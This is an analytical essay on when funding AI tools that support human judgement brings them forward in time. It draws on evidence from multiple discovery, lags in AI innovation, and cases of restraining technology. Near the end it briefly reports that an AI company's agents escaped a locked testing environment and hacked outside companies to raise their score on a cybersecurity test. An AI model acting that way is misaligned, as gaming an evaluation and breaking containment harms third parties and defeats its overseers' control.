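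By April 2026, according to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, many useful tools needed only development work, whereas two years earlier the main constraint had been the quality of the underlying models. The paper predicts that AI will take over much of the development work too, so that anyone willing to pay for enough computing power can build strong tools quickly. If so, a small group will find it harder to keep a lead in software than in users' trust or in reliable ways to tell good advice from bad.

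### How much of a lead falls in a critical period

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that a short-lived acceleration can still be worthwhile if it comes at a crucial time or if it persists. The first condition depends on there being a critical period, a limited time when having a capability matters far more than it does before or after.

Suppose the group releases its tool in month 10 and a company would otherwise have released an equally good one in month 18. If the critical period runs from month *s* to month *e*, the group adds

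min(18, *e*) − max(10, *s*)

months of use inside it, or none if the result is negative. The middle column of the table assumes that officials start using a tool on the day of its release. The right-hand column allows nine months for procurement, security checks and training, so that officials start in month 19 with the group and in month 27 without it.

| Critical period | Months gained with immediate use | Months gained with a nine-month adoption delay |
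|---|---|---|
| Month 6 to month 24 | 8 | 5 |
| Month 12 to month 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Month 24 to month 36 | 0 | 3 |

If officials use the tool immediately, the group supplies it for the entire short critical period, when they would otherwise have had nothing. If the critical period starts in month 24, the group adds nothing, because the company's tool has already been available for six months. If adoption of both tools is delayed equally, the lead is still eight months but comes later, so the group misses the short period entirely and happens to catch part of the one starting in month 24.

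In practice the delays will probably differ. If the company already supplies the ministry, officials might start using its tool just two months after release, in month 20. The group would then be only one month ahead in use, despite finishing eight months earlier.

The group might therefore achieve more by shortening the delay than by writing software. Suppose it helped the ministry prepare its rules and security checks, so that officials could start using any suitable tool within three months instead of nine. Without the group building anything, officials would have the company's tool six months earlier, in month 21 instead of month 27.

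Nobody knows in advance when the critical period will fall. For a lead of known length, the expected number of critical months is the sum of each month's chance of falling in that period. If the chance is 10% for every month, an eight-month lead includes 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 expected critical months. That may be enough if a critical month is worth many ordinary ones. If it is worth 50, the lead's expected value is 0.8 × 50 + 7.2 = 47.2 ordinary months.

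Replacing an uncertain date with its average can give the wrong answer. Suppose the company is equally likely to release its tool in month 11 or month 25, an average of month 18. With immediate use and a critical period from month 12 to month 15, the group gains nothing in the first case and three months in the second. Its average gain is 1.5 months, but putting month 18 into the formula gives three.

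I think the most serious weakness in the argument is that critical periods are hard to foresee. Anyone can justify speeding up a tool by supposing that it will arrive just in time. Some important decisions have known dates, such as a treaty negotiation or a vote on whether software may deny people benefits. A funder can ask applicants which decision their tool should inform and when officials will make it. Pandemics and sudden advances in AI have no known date, so a group can only try to have a tool ready for them and keep it working.

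Vaintrob adds that a month's lead is worth more when AI improves faster. She and Cotton-Barratt stress that a tool that keeps up with the best models can be much more capable than one that lags by a few months. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months, it grows 2.2-fold in eight months. At METR's more recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, it grows 4.7-fold. But faster progress also helps the company catch up. If AI improves twice as fast and the company builds its tool in half the time, the two effects cancel. Faster progress therefore makes a lead more valuable only where something, such as a ministry's procurement rules, keeps the company from speeding up as much as the models do.

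### How a lead can last

A lead that ends before the critical period begins could still be valuable if it meets the second condition, persistence. Suppose that when the company releases its tool in month 18, officials' tools are eight months ahead of where they would otherwise have been, and that this advantage halves every year. When the critical period begins in month 24, their tools would still be 8 × 0.5^0.5 ≈ 5.7 months ahead, even though the simple formula assigns no value to the group's lead in that period.

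Vaintrob suggests one way a temporary lead could speed up later progress. A team with better forecasting tools can collect data sooner or automate part of its own research, and so bring forward the systems that will replace its first product.

The collection of past decisions suggested earlier would also be slow to copy. If the group spends a year following what happens after clinics close, a rival that starts later will also need a year, however many chips it owns. Forethought recommends collecting this kind of data now because the work moves at human speed and more AI labour may not shorten it much.

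Trust can also make a lead last, since people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. That is good only if the first tool deserves the trust. Forethought worries that an early but mediocre product could become hard to dislodge, especially if its maker has a commercial reason to let it recommend itself over better rivals. It replies that some tool will get a first-mover advantage in any case, so people who worry about this shouldn't leave building it to those who don't. It also wants outsiders to be able to audit such tools, which would give a ministry a reason to change its mind later.

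### A market that may not stay open

Forethought looks for useful tools that customers neglect, whereas Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, expects customers to pay for assistive AI, at least for a while. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing models that learn from one person's data and work only for that person, so Drago, like Mechanize's founders, has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

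Drago argues that a technology with harmful effects creates a countermarket, meaning demand for a remedy. As companies automate jobs, workers will want tools that keep them competitive with the machines. An automation contract may bring in more money than a worker's subscription, but workers far outnumber companies. Large organisations also tend to buy on fixed cycles, while individuals can try a new product at once. Companies that make tools for workers would therefore get more feedback than those selling automation, and improve faster.

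Drago also expects a learning curve, in which a technology gets cheaper as its makers serve more people. This happened with solar power. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time the number of customers doubles. A company that grows from 10,000 customers to 80,000 has doubled its customers three times, which brings costs down to 0.8³ = 51% of their starting level. If half of those 80,000 people lose their jobs before they can subscribe, the company reaches only 40,000, and costs fall only to 64%.

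Drago thinks toolmakers need to start now because workers are good customers only while they have money. If automation takes away enough of their income, even assistive tools that were once competitive might become too expensive compared with the alternatives. In terms of the timing model, the critical period has already begun and will end when workers' purchasing power collapses. A tool released after that may have hardly any buyers, however good it is.

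This partly answers the objection that employers, who usually choose the software, may not value a worker's judgement. A freelance translator can buy a personal assistant without asking anyone, but an official usually can't put confidential case files into one, so the ten-person group would still have to persuade the ministry.

Even where workers can buy their own tools, the market may not protect them as a group. If a tool lets one adviser do the work of two, the employer may keep the adviser who has it and dismiss the other, so both have a reason to subscribe but one may still lose their job. Drago also relied on agents still being clumsy in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. The feedback that improves an assistive tool can often help train an agent for the same work. The market Drago describes may well be large, but it is less clear that it would hold back automation for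 long.

### An early trial on X

Fact-checking is on Forethought's list of promising applications, and it has already had a large public trial. On the social network X, volunteers write short corrections called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In July 2025, X began letting people submit notes written by AI.

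One of the first AI systems to write Community Notes received money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Foundation. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung, one of its builders, reports that it wrote the first AI note to win public approval, and doubts that the team would have done the work without this funding.

AI writers then spread quickly. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. Their monthly share of all new notes rose from 0.2% to 12.7%. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of the notes written by people. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes X displayed, according to the news outlet Indicator.

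The AI accounts and the volunteers mostly wrote about different posts, so their display rates are hard to compare. Li (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, therefore looked at raters who had judged every note on the same post. These raters still found the AI notes significantly more helpful.

This is good evidence that small teams can build a useful epistemic tool and get it to a large public. Indicator describes the people behind the AI writers as "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The case is much weaker evidence that the first team's head start mattered. Nobody could submit AI notes until X allowed it, and two dozen accounts were doing so within about eight months. Without the grant, another team would probably have had the first approved note only slightly later. The builder's doubt is about whether the first team would have done the work, not whether X would have had AI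 notes.

The trial also supports Vaintrob's repeated worry about adoption. Columbia Journalism Review found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since September, by people and AI alike, were still unrated. Another AI writer adds little if volunteer raters don't have time to read its notes. But better notes use the raters' time more efficiently. R Street calculates that AI writers needed 304 ratings for each note that X displayed, compared with 908 for people.

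Speed matters here because each misleading post has a short critical period, while people are still sharing it. Research cited by Columbia Journalism Review found that a visible note reduces a post's reposts and likes. But among notes that got a verdict, the median wait after submission was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.058). An AI writer may save time by noticing the post and drafting the correction sooner, but its note then needs a verdict from the same volunteers who judge human notes.

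Other projects are at an earlier stage. According to a reply on Forethought's newsletter, several from the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 fellowship are continuing, some with the foundation's support. A funder can infer from this that somebody still thinks they are worth pursuing, but not yet that they made anything happen sooner.

### The risk of speeding up AI as a whole

Some tools might also bring forward the dangers they are meant to reduce. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this is a minor concern for applications that are peripheral to AI research, such as negotiation tools. These might attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. The net effect on the pace of AI is probably very small in either direction.

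Tools that automate research are different because methods that work in one field may spread to others. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would weigh the benefit of having such a tool earlier against the benefit of the extra time to prepare if nobody pursued it.

Suppose that without the group, a reasoning tool would arrive in month 18 and capable agents in month 20, giving officials two months with the tool before agents arrive. If the group releases its tool in month 10, and the extra excitement about AI brings agents forward to month 19, officials have nine months with the tool, but everybody preparing in other ways, such as by writing laws, has one month less.

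Suppose the group instead invents a method that lets models work alone for much longer, which brings both technologies forward by eight months. The tool arrives in month 10 and agents in month 12. Officials still have only two months to use the tool before agents arrive, and everybody else has eight fewer months to prepare.

People who want AI to advance faster will count those eight months as a benefit. Automated safety research is the hardest case for people who fear faster progress. Forethought thinks this research could determine whether safety techniques keep up with more powerful systems, but an AI system that can design and run safety experiments can probably do much of the same work for a team trying to make models more capable.

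## How long others would have taken: evidence from multiple discovery

The eight-month lead in these examples was an assumption. The true figure is hard to find, because once officials have the ten-person group's tool, nobody can observe how long they would have waited for another one. The best indirect evidence comes from multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. If a second team was about to finish, the first team's counterfactual lag was short.

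The telephone and the jet engine are famous cases of multiple discovery, and sociologists have collected many more. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 in 1922, and Robert Merton had found more than 260 by 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's conclusion that all scientific discoveries, including those that seem to have had only one discoverer, are "in principle multiples".

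Such a list, however long, can't show what share of all discoveries were multiples. Those 150 cases would be half of all discoveries if there were 300 in total, but only one in a thousand if there were 150,000. Counting the discoveries that people made only once doesn't solve the problem either. Once a result is widely known, nobody has much reason to discover it again, so a discovery with a single discoverer may have had a dozen other people close to making it.

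Most of the people who tried and failed also left no record. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, accepted that this makes multiple discoveries "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Suppose five teams each have an independent 30% chance of building a good argument analyser within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, and the chance that two or more do is 47%. A funder who backed only one team would have had a 30% chance of getting an analyser, even though a historian who later found two successes might decide that one of the teams was unnecessary. Merton warned funders about this reasoning, and added that a second discovery often helps the first to get noticed.

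### How often a rival gets there first

To find a rate, researchers have to start with a whole population of projects and count how many had rivals. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to do this.

The oldest is Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. In it, 63% said that another researcher had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their projects, the second figure implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project.

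Structural biology has better data. Biologists who work out a protein's shape must deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. These races involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. Between submission and publication, a project had about a 3% chance of losing a race. The structural biologists they surveyed estimated this chance at 27%, so people in a competitive field can greatly overestimate how close their rivals are.

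Painter and colleagues studied words in articles on evolutionary medicine. Between 2007 and 2011, authors introduced 3,488 new technical terms that reappeared in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) were each introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers shared an author, so Clancy thinks the rate of independent discovery was closer to 2–3%.

Patents give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, and the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period, a rate of 0.02%. That rate leaves out rivals who never applied or who gave up before the office decided.

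Clancy then uses the rates from academic papers to estimate how long an idea would wait if its discoverer dropped it. Suppose the chance that somebody else publishes it is *h* in any given year. The chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is

(1 − *h*)²⁰.

With *h* at 3%, this is 0.97²⁰ = 54%, and with *h* at 2% it is 0.98²⁰ = 67%. If a project takes two years and the 2–3% risk covers the whole two years, the range rises to 74–82%. The table also gives the median wait, the time by which there is an even chance that somebody else has published.

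| Yearly chance that someone else publishes | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 50% | About one in a million | 1 year |

The protein data suggest a higher yearly rate than Clancy uses, because those races cover only the few months between deposit and publication. A rival finished during that time in about 2.5% of cases. If the period averaged four months, the yearly rate was about 7%, and the chance that nobody would solve the structure in 20 years falls to a little over 20%. This higher rate weakens the case against replaceability in the first two rows, which would refute the argument for most research if taken literally.

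Evidence from longer periods is less precise. Clancy estimates that inventors independently reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a later decade. Examiners cite 14% of patents when rejecting a later application as not new, and at most 57% of those rejections end the application. Clancy multiplies the two shares to get the estimate, but puts little weight on it because many inventors look up existing patents and give up when they find a match, while others copy a patent and hope the examiner won't notice.

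Wars have occasionally kept researchers from learning about each other's work. During the First World War, the share of citations going to enemy scientists' papers fell by 85%, and the topics the two sides studied became less similar. The Cold War separated mathematicians for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before a Soviet colleague told him that people in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that a large and talented community can miss something that another has already found.

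### Important ideas have more rivals

These calculations give every idea the same chance of rediscovery, which is clearly wrong. Suppose instead that 90% of ideas have a 0.5% yearly chance and the other 10% have a 20.5% chance, which keeps the average at 2.5%. After 20 years, about 82% of the ideas would still not have been rediscovered, compared with 60% if every idea had the average chance. Among the 10% with the higher chance, that share would be only about 1%.

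Real research seems to be uneven in a similar way. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists knew before they started work. More promising proteins drew many more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on structures that several teams had solved also received more citations, 26 in five years compared with 17 for other structures. In Hagstrom's survey, highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race. Valuable patents are also more likely than others to block a later application.

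Clancy therefore suggests a yearly rate of perhaps 10% for important papers, as an illustration rather than a measurement. He concludes that the main body of human knowledge is robust, but the way its smaller branches develop is not. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only later are the most fragile, because few people are looking for them.

Competition also affects quality. Stein (2021) found that scientists completed the more promising protein structures faster but less well. A group that stays out of a crowded field may therefore delay discoveries only slightly, but it may leave the work to people who are rushing.

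### How long major inventions waited

Clancy's studies mostly cover ordinary papers and patents. The rates are much higher for major inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other inventors of each. He found more than one effort of some kind for 105 of them (55%), and for 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or nearly did.

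The smaller number is the better guide to replaceability, because the larger one includes ideas that somebody described in plausible detail but did not build. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, when he almost certainly could not have found good enough materials to make one work. Potter also had to judge whether efforts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently began after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's, so he was a copier rather than a second inventor. Stainless steel is a much clearer case, because its seven discoverers, in four countries, did not know of one another.

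Potter's rate is far higher than Clancy's but well below Lemley's for significant technologies. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley says almost all of these had two or more nearly simultaneous inventors. These figures may not show how often someone else would have made the invention without the first inventor. They may be too low because the records omit rivals who gave up early, or too high because priority disputes make famous multiples easy to find. Potter saw no clear change in the overall rate between 1800 and 1970, and little difference between kinds of invention.

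He also thought his results weakened Clancy's worry about ideas that nobody recognises in advance, because his sample included some of those ideas and the overall rate was high anyway. But he called this weak evidence, and a list of historic inventions cannot include any that everyone has overlooked.

In a later study, Potter used Claude to ask whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not, and that most useful technologies appeared quite quickly once they were possible. The aeroplane, for instance, was not possible until engines were powerful enough for their weight. This supports the determinists on major inventions, but some good ideas came later than they could have. Marginal Revolution had earlier suggested randomised clinical trials and experimental economics as examples. Both are methods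 rather than machines, as is a better way to score officials' decisions.

The length of any such wait depends on when we start counting. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* argues that we should count from when an invention becomes practical and economically viable, not from when somebody could first build a prototype. Early light bulbs worked but burned out too quickly to be practical. Similarly, a language model that made up half its objections could have powered a demonstration of an argument analyser, but not a product that a ministry could use.

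### Four innovations in AI

Waits in recent AI have been much shorter than the medians in the table above. The next table dates four important innovations. The third column lists the nearest earlier or parallel work from outside the original team, and the last gives the replication lag, which is the time others took to match the innovation after seeing that it worked.

| Innovation | First release | Nearest rival | Replication lag |
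|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | Facebook's convolutional translator, May 2017 | 6 months, to Amazon's Sockeye toolkit |
| Learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind paper, June 2017; OpenAI's InstructGPT, January 2022 | TAMER, University of Texas, 2009 | 3 months from InstructGPT, to Anthropic's published assistant |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, November 2022 | Google's LaMDA, announced May 2021 | 3.5 months, to Anthropic's Claude |
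| Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | 10 weeks, to a preview of DeepSeek's R1 |

The transformer is the network design behind most large language models. It lets a model connect every word in a passage directly with every other, instead of passing information along one word at a time. Facebook's system, released a month earlier, also stopped processing words strictly in order, but it mostly combined neighbouring words. Facebook was therefore seeking the same gain in speed with a different design. Google published its method and code, so six months is a generous estimate of how long copying took.

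It is much harder to estimate how long the transformer would have taken without Google's paper. Gwern's *You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches a path from simple word statistics to the transformer in which nearly every step follows from a flaw in the previous one. The trickiest step is from dynamic convolutions to self-attention, which calculates how relevant every word is to every other word. But Gwern wrote this as an imaginary history for teaching, and says researchers actually found the transformer through a huge amount of trial and error. Two of the steps, dynamic convolutions (2019) and a design called MLP-Mixer (2021), were published after the transformer. So although the path looks obvious in hindsight, it is weak evidence of how soon others would have invented the transformer.

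Learning from human feedback shows how much the lag depends on the starting date. The method trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. The 2017 paper tried it on video games and simulated robots, and TAMER had trained simple game-playing programs on people's ratings years before. Anthropic published details of a similar assistant about three months after InstructGPT, OpenAI's first language model of this kind for customers, but nearly five years after the 2017 paper. Anthropic's work was also not independent, because two of its co-founders, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had co-written the 2017 paper.

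Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, assessed its effects in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023. Some critics thought the work had sped up dangerous AI by making chatbots more useful. Christiano replied that it had made little difference to companies' results so far, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected human feedback to matter more over time, but thought it was also becoming more certain that others would have used it anyway. He was defending his own work, but his first argument is important. If a different method works nearly as well, the originators' counterfactual impact can be small even if nobody else would have invented their method for years.

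ChatGPT needed no technical breakthrough that rivals lacked. Google had announced a conversational model 18 months earlier, and Meta had put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022. But ChatGPT's popularity showed how many people wanted such a product, and within four months Anthropic had released Claude and Google had opened its chatbot Bard to the public. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, its rivals might well have stayed cautious for another year.

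With o1, OpenAI showed that a model could solve harder problems if reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the method, but DeepSeek had a preview of a similar model ready ten weeks after o1-preview was released. In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 with downloadable weights and a detailed paper. It had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before o1-preview, so it would probably have built a reasoning model anyway, though perhaps with less urgency.

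All four cases are famous successes from a field with plenty of money and talent, so they are weak evidence about typical projects. They are also far more like the important ideas in Clancy's evidence than like a tool for one ministry.

### Why copying is quicker than getting there alone

Using the replication lag to estimate the counterfactual lag would usually understate the originators' importance, although the replication lag is much easier to observe. Rivals who see a working product learn that the problem is solvable and that customers want the solution, and they often learn which approach to take. Their managers will then pay for work that had seemed too risky.

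Suppose rivals together have a 3% chance each month of finishing a tool that nobody has yet shown to work. Their median wait is 23 months. If a successful launch raises their chance to 20% a month, the median wait from then on is about three months. Someone who sees a copy three months after the launch and concludes that the originators brought the tool forward by three months will underestimate their effect by more than a year and a half.

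Occasionally the replication lag overstates how long others would have taken. Hill and Stein studied teams that lost a race after starting their experiments but before depositing a structure. These teams took 1.4 years longer to go from collecting data to depositing than teams that lost after depositing. The delayed teams often added more structures or more analysis, since the original result was no longer new. In such cases the rival would have finished sooner without the first team. A company may also cancel a planned product when a competitor releases one first, or wait for a patent to expire. The replication lag is therefore not a strict lower limit, though in AI, where companies rush to match each other's launches, it will more often be too short than too long.

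### Whether AI is shortening the lags

AI is now speeding up AI research. METR, which had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

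If every developer's work doubled in speed, a lag of eight months would shrink to four. But METR assessed only one company, which has unreleased models. A follower without equally good models may speed up less and so take longer to match the leader. Faster research inside frontier companies could therefore shorten the lags between them while lengthening the lag for everyone else.

Copying finished software has become much easier for outsiders too. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had also appeared. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that games suit this work because an AI agent can automatically check its version against the original.

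Before the ten-person group builds its analyser, somebody has to notice that officials need one, decide what it should do and find out which objections a minister would take seriously. AI can help with all of this, but it can't check its work against a finished product, as it can when cloning one. The clones are therefore strong evidence that replication lags for software are falling, but much weaker evidence about counterfactual lags. As the gap between the two lags grows, the date of the first copy will become a worse guide to what the originators contributed.

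Even if the group loses its technical lead within weeks of launch, it may have given officials the tool a year or more earlier than they would otherwise have had it.

### Measuring the lag of a small tool

None of these rates comes from tools like the group's. An argument analyser for officials differs from both the random papers and the historic inventions, and few people seem to be competing to build one. A funder who wants a better estimate would have to collect data before the launch, because afterwards every rival will have seen the group's tool.

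The group should first record when the tool became practical. Developers can often still run older models, so the group could test each one in its finished tool on the same briefings. If models first passed the test in March 2026 and nobody had built a usable product by December, the delay was already nine months. A long delay suggests that the field is neglected, though it may also mean that customers don't want the product.

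Funders could also copy the Protein Data Bank's most useful feature by having groups and companies deposit a dated, confidential description of each project, with regular progress notes, for a trusted body to open some years later. The records would include failed and abandoned projects, which Merton found missing from the history of science, and would show who was already working on an analyser before the group announced its own. But large companies would have little reason to take part, so the records would probably miss some of the most important rivals.

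The most direct evidence might come from proposals that nobody funded. Suppose a funder lists 40 such proposals, checks every month whether anyone has built an equivalent tool, and counts the months for each proposal until somebody builds one or the study ends. If others build 12 of the tools, and the waits for all 40 proposals add up to 600 months, the estimated rate is 12 ÷ 600 = 2% a month, with a median wait of about 34 months. Leaving out the 28 unbuilt tools would make the wait look much shorter than it was.

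Ideas that a funder rejects are probably less attractive than those it supports, so other people may take longer to build them. A funder could reduce this bias by listing only the proposals it narrowly rejected, or by choosing at random among the borderline ones. It should also test every substitute on the same briefings as the original design, since a tool that arrives after 34 months and catches half as many flaws is not a full substitute.

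## Whether competitive pressure can be restrained or redirected

Giving officials a tool a year early does little lasting good if competition then forces them to hand their decisions to AI agents. Barnett and colleagues expect competition to do this, because they doubt that competing countries can do without a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages. They and their critics argue largely from the same few cases.

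| Technology | Arrival | Order | Timing | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Nobody prevented it | War put the bomb before the power station | Opposition slowed it in some countries | Neighbouring countries rely on it to very different degrees |
| Nuclear weapons | No agreement prevented them | They came before nuclear electricity | Most countries able to build them have not | No country has used one in war since 1945 |
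| Human cloning | No confirmed case | People cloned animals and stopped there | Held back for about a generation so far | Unknown |
| Strong encryption | It existed before the controls | The controls changed little | The controls slowed its spread for a few years | An attempt to build in government access failed |
| Renewable electricity | It existed before the subsidies | It became cheap before fossil fuels ran short | Subsidies made it competitive sooner | Power grids now use a different mix of sources |

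### Nuclear technology and the test of substitutes

Submarines support Barnett and colleagues' view that nuclear power was easy to restrain only because it had substitutes. American power companies had other ways to generate electricity, and they almost stopped ordering reactors. The US Navy went on building them long afterward because a reactor can keep a submarine underwater for months, which a diesel engine cannot.

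Because other sources of electricity can replace nuclear power, countries have had a lot of choice about whether to use it. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France, which is in the same single market, still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Competition has not forced either country to copy the other. If officials with good assistive tools could do nearly as well as AI agents, ministries might have a similar choice about whether to use agents for decades.

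Nuclear weapons are a better example for determinists, since no conventional weapon can match them. Yet only nine countries have them. Many others could build them, and South Africa dismantled its own. A determinist can answer that Germany and Japan have a substitute in American protection, but people negotiated those alliances. If restraint depends on having a substitute, and people can sometimes create one, they can restrain more technologies than those that already have substitutes.

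### Cloning, encryption and the ease of copying

Human cloning is poor evidence that anyone could keep AI agents from arriving. It looks like a real exception, but Barnett and colleagues reasonably set it aside because its benefits would come slowly. A cloned genius would need twenty years to grow up, whereas an AI agent can start work on the day a company releases it.

The best reply is that supporters of steering would count a long delay as an enormous success, even if agents arrived in the end. If people held agents back for as long as they have held back cloning, officials would work with assistive tools for a generation, and legislators would have that long to settle which decisions an agent may make.

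Encryption is the determinists' best example of a government failing to change the form a technology takes. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict who could have strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, and tried to change its design by promoting the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues report that both efforts collapsed within five years as encryption software spread online.

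The same case counts against the view that small actors cannot matter. A single programmer, Phil Zimmermann, wrote the first version of PGP, one of the best-known programs that spread in this way. But people wanted PGP, and copying it cost almost nothing. A small group trying to hold agents back would have neither advantage.

Some technologies are much harder to copy. China kept silk production from spreading west for centuries after the Silk Road opened, although foreigners would have profited hugely from it. They needed silkworms and the skill to raise them, which are harder to obtain than a digital file. Frontier AI is in between. Anyone who obtains a finished model's parameters can copy them, but training a new frontier model takes huge data centres, which inspectors could find.

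### How governments redirected competition

Drago sees renewable energy as the model for steering AI. In Drago's account, fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, but governments and investors funded renewables until they became competitive. This example undermines the test of substitutes more than any other, because a list of coal's substitutes made in 1980 would probably have left out solar power.

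Assistive tools are harder to make competitive than renewables. Solar electricity does the same job as coal electricity, but a department that buys an argument analyser instead of automating the work still has to pay the official who uses it. Subsidies for renewables also took decades and far more money than any small actor has. Drago accepts that countries had a long time between industrialising and facing catastrophic climate change, and that automation may allow much less.

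Drago's other example is the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon and gave the makers of integrated circuits a stable early market. No ordinary customer would have paid for the programme. The American government paid for it largely because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union, so Apollo is evidence that people can redirect competition, but not that they can escape it.

### Whether anything could prove the determinists wrong

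Drago also argues that nothing could falsify Barnett and colleagues' position, because they first claim that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and later limit the claim to technologies with decisive advantages. They can then say that a technology people never developed had no decisive advantage, and that one people developed early at great expense isn't a counterexample either.

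The charge is fair about their use of history but less fair about their forecast. They predict that agents will offer a decisive advantage and that any country that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world. Events could prove both predictions wrong.

Drago's claim that three choices brought general AI decades closer is hard to believe. Google published the transformer, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago's example does show real choices, none of which obviously maximised profit. But Facebook was pursuing the same gain in speed as Google's transformer team, and Google already had a chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

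### Divergent societies and decisive people

The peoples of ancient Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built a road more than sixty miles long. Cahokia became a complex and dominant society without writing. Matthijs Maas has collected many such examples of societies taking different technological paths, and he defends their use as evidence in *No True Scotland*.

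Determinists sometimes reply that such societies were not truly technological. Maas points out that this can make the argument circular. If people define civilisations as the societies that built monuments, roads and armies, then every civilisation built them by definition. A better version of the reply counts only the paths that led towards the industrial revolution. But historians disagree about whether the revolution depended mainly on coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement, so nobody can be sure which earlier technologies were necessary.

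These cases count against the strong thesis that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and manner. They are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that competition spreads technologies with large advantages. The Maya had no neighbours with carts, so they lost nothing to rivals by going without them. It is also possible that nobody decided against carts. Societies can diverge by accident, which would not help anyone who wants to steer technology on purpose.

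Other critics argue that a few events and people have most of the influence over history. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Another officer might have passed on the warning and set off a nuclear war, which would have changed the date of almost every later invention.

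Petrov's case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that choices make no difference in the long run. But he affected how people used a technology that both sides already had, and nobody could have known beforehand that he was the person to support. Many accidents also cancel out. If five teams are working on the same invention, losing one often changes nothing.

The most important objection to the weaker claim is that humanity's ability to act together can change. Competitive selection works on groups that cannot make and enforce agreements. If they got better at negotiating and at checking whether others were complying, they could all forgo a technology that each would adopt alone. The historical record would then be a poor guide to the future. A determinist can reply that the people building this ability are also in a race, which they may lose. Still, small actors can do useful work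 on it, including on the negotiation tools that Forethought recommends.

### Changing the incentives of companies in a race

The frontier companies tested this ability in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

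In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both slowed down. Suppose a company scores 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both companies slow down, 2 if both race and 1 if only its rival races. Racing always earns it one more point, so both companies race and score 2 each, although they would each have scored 3 if both had slowed down.

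A penalty for racing can change this, but only if it takes away more than one point on average. The penalty must exceed two points if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and ten points if they catch only a tenth. Better inspection can therefore deter racing as much as a harsher penalty.

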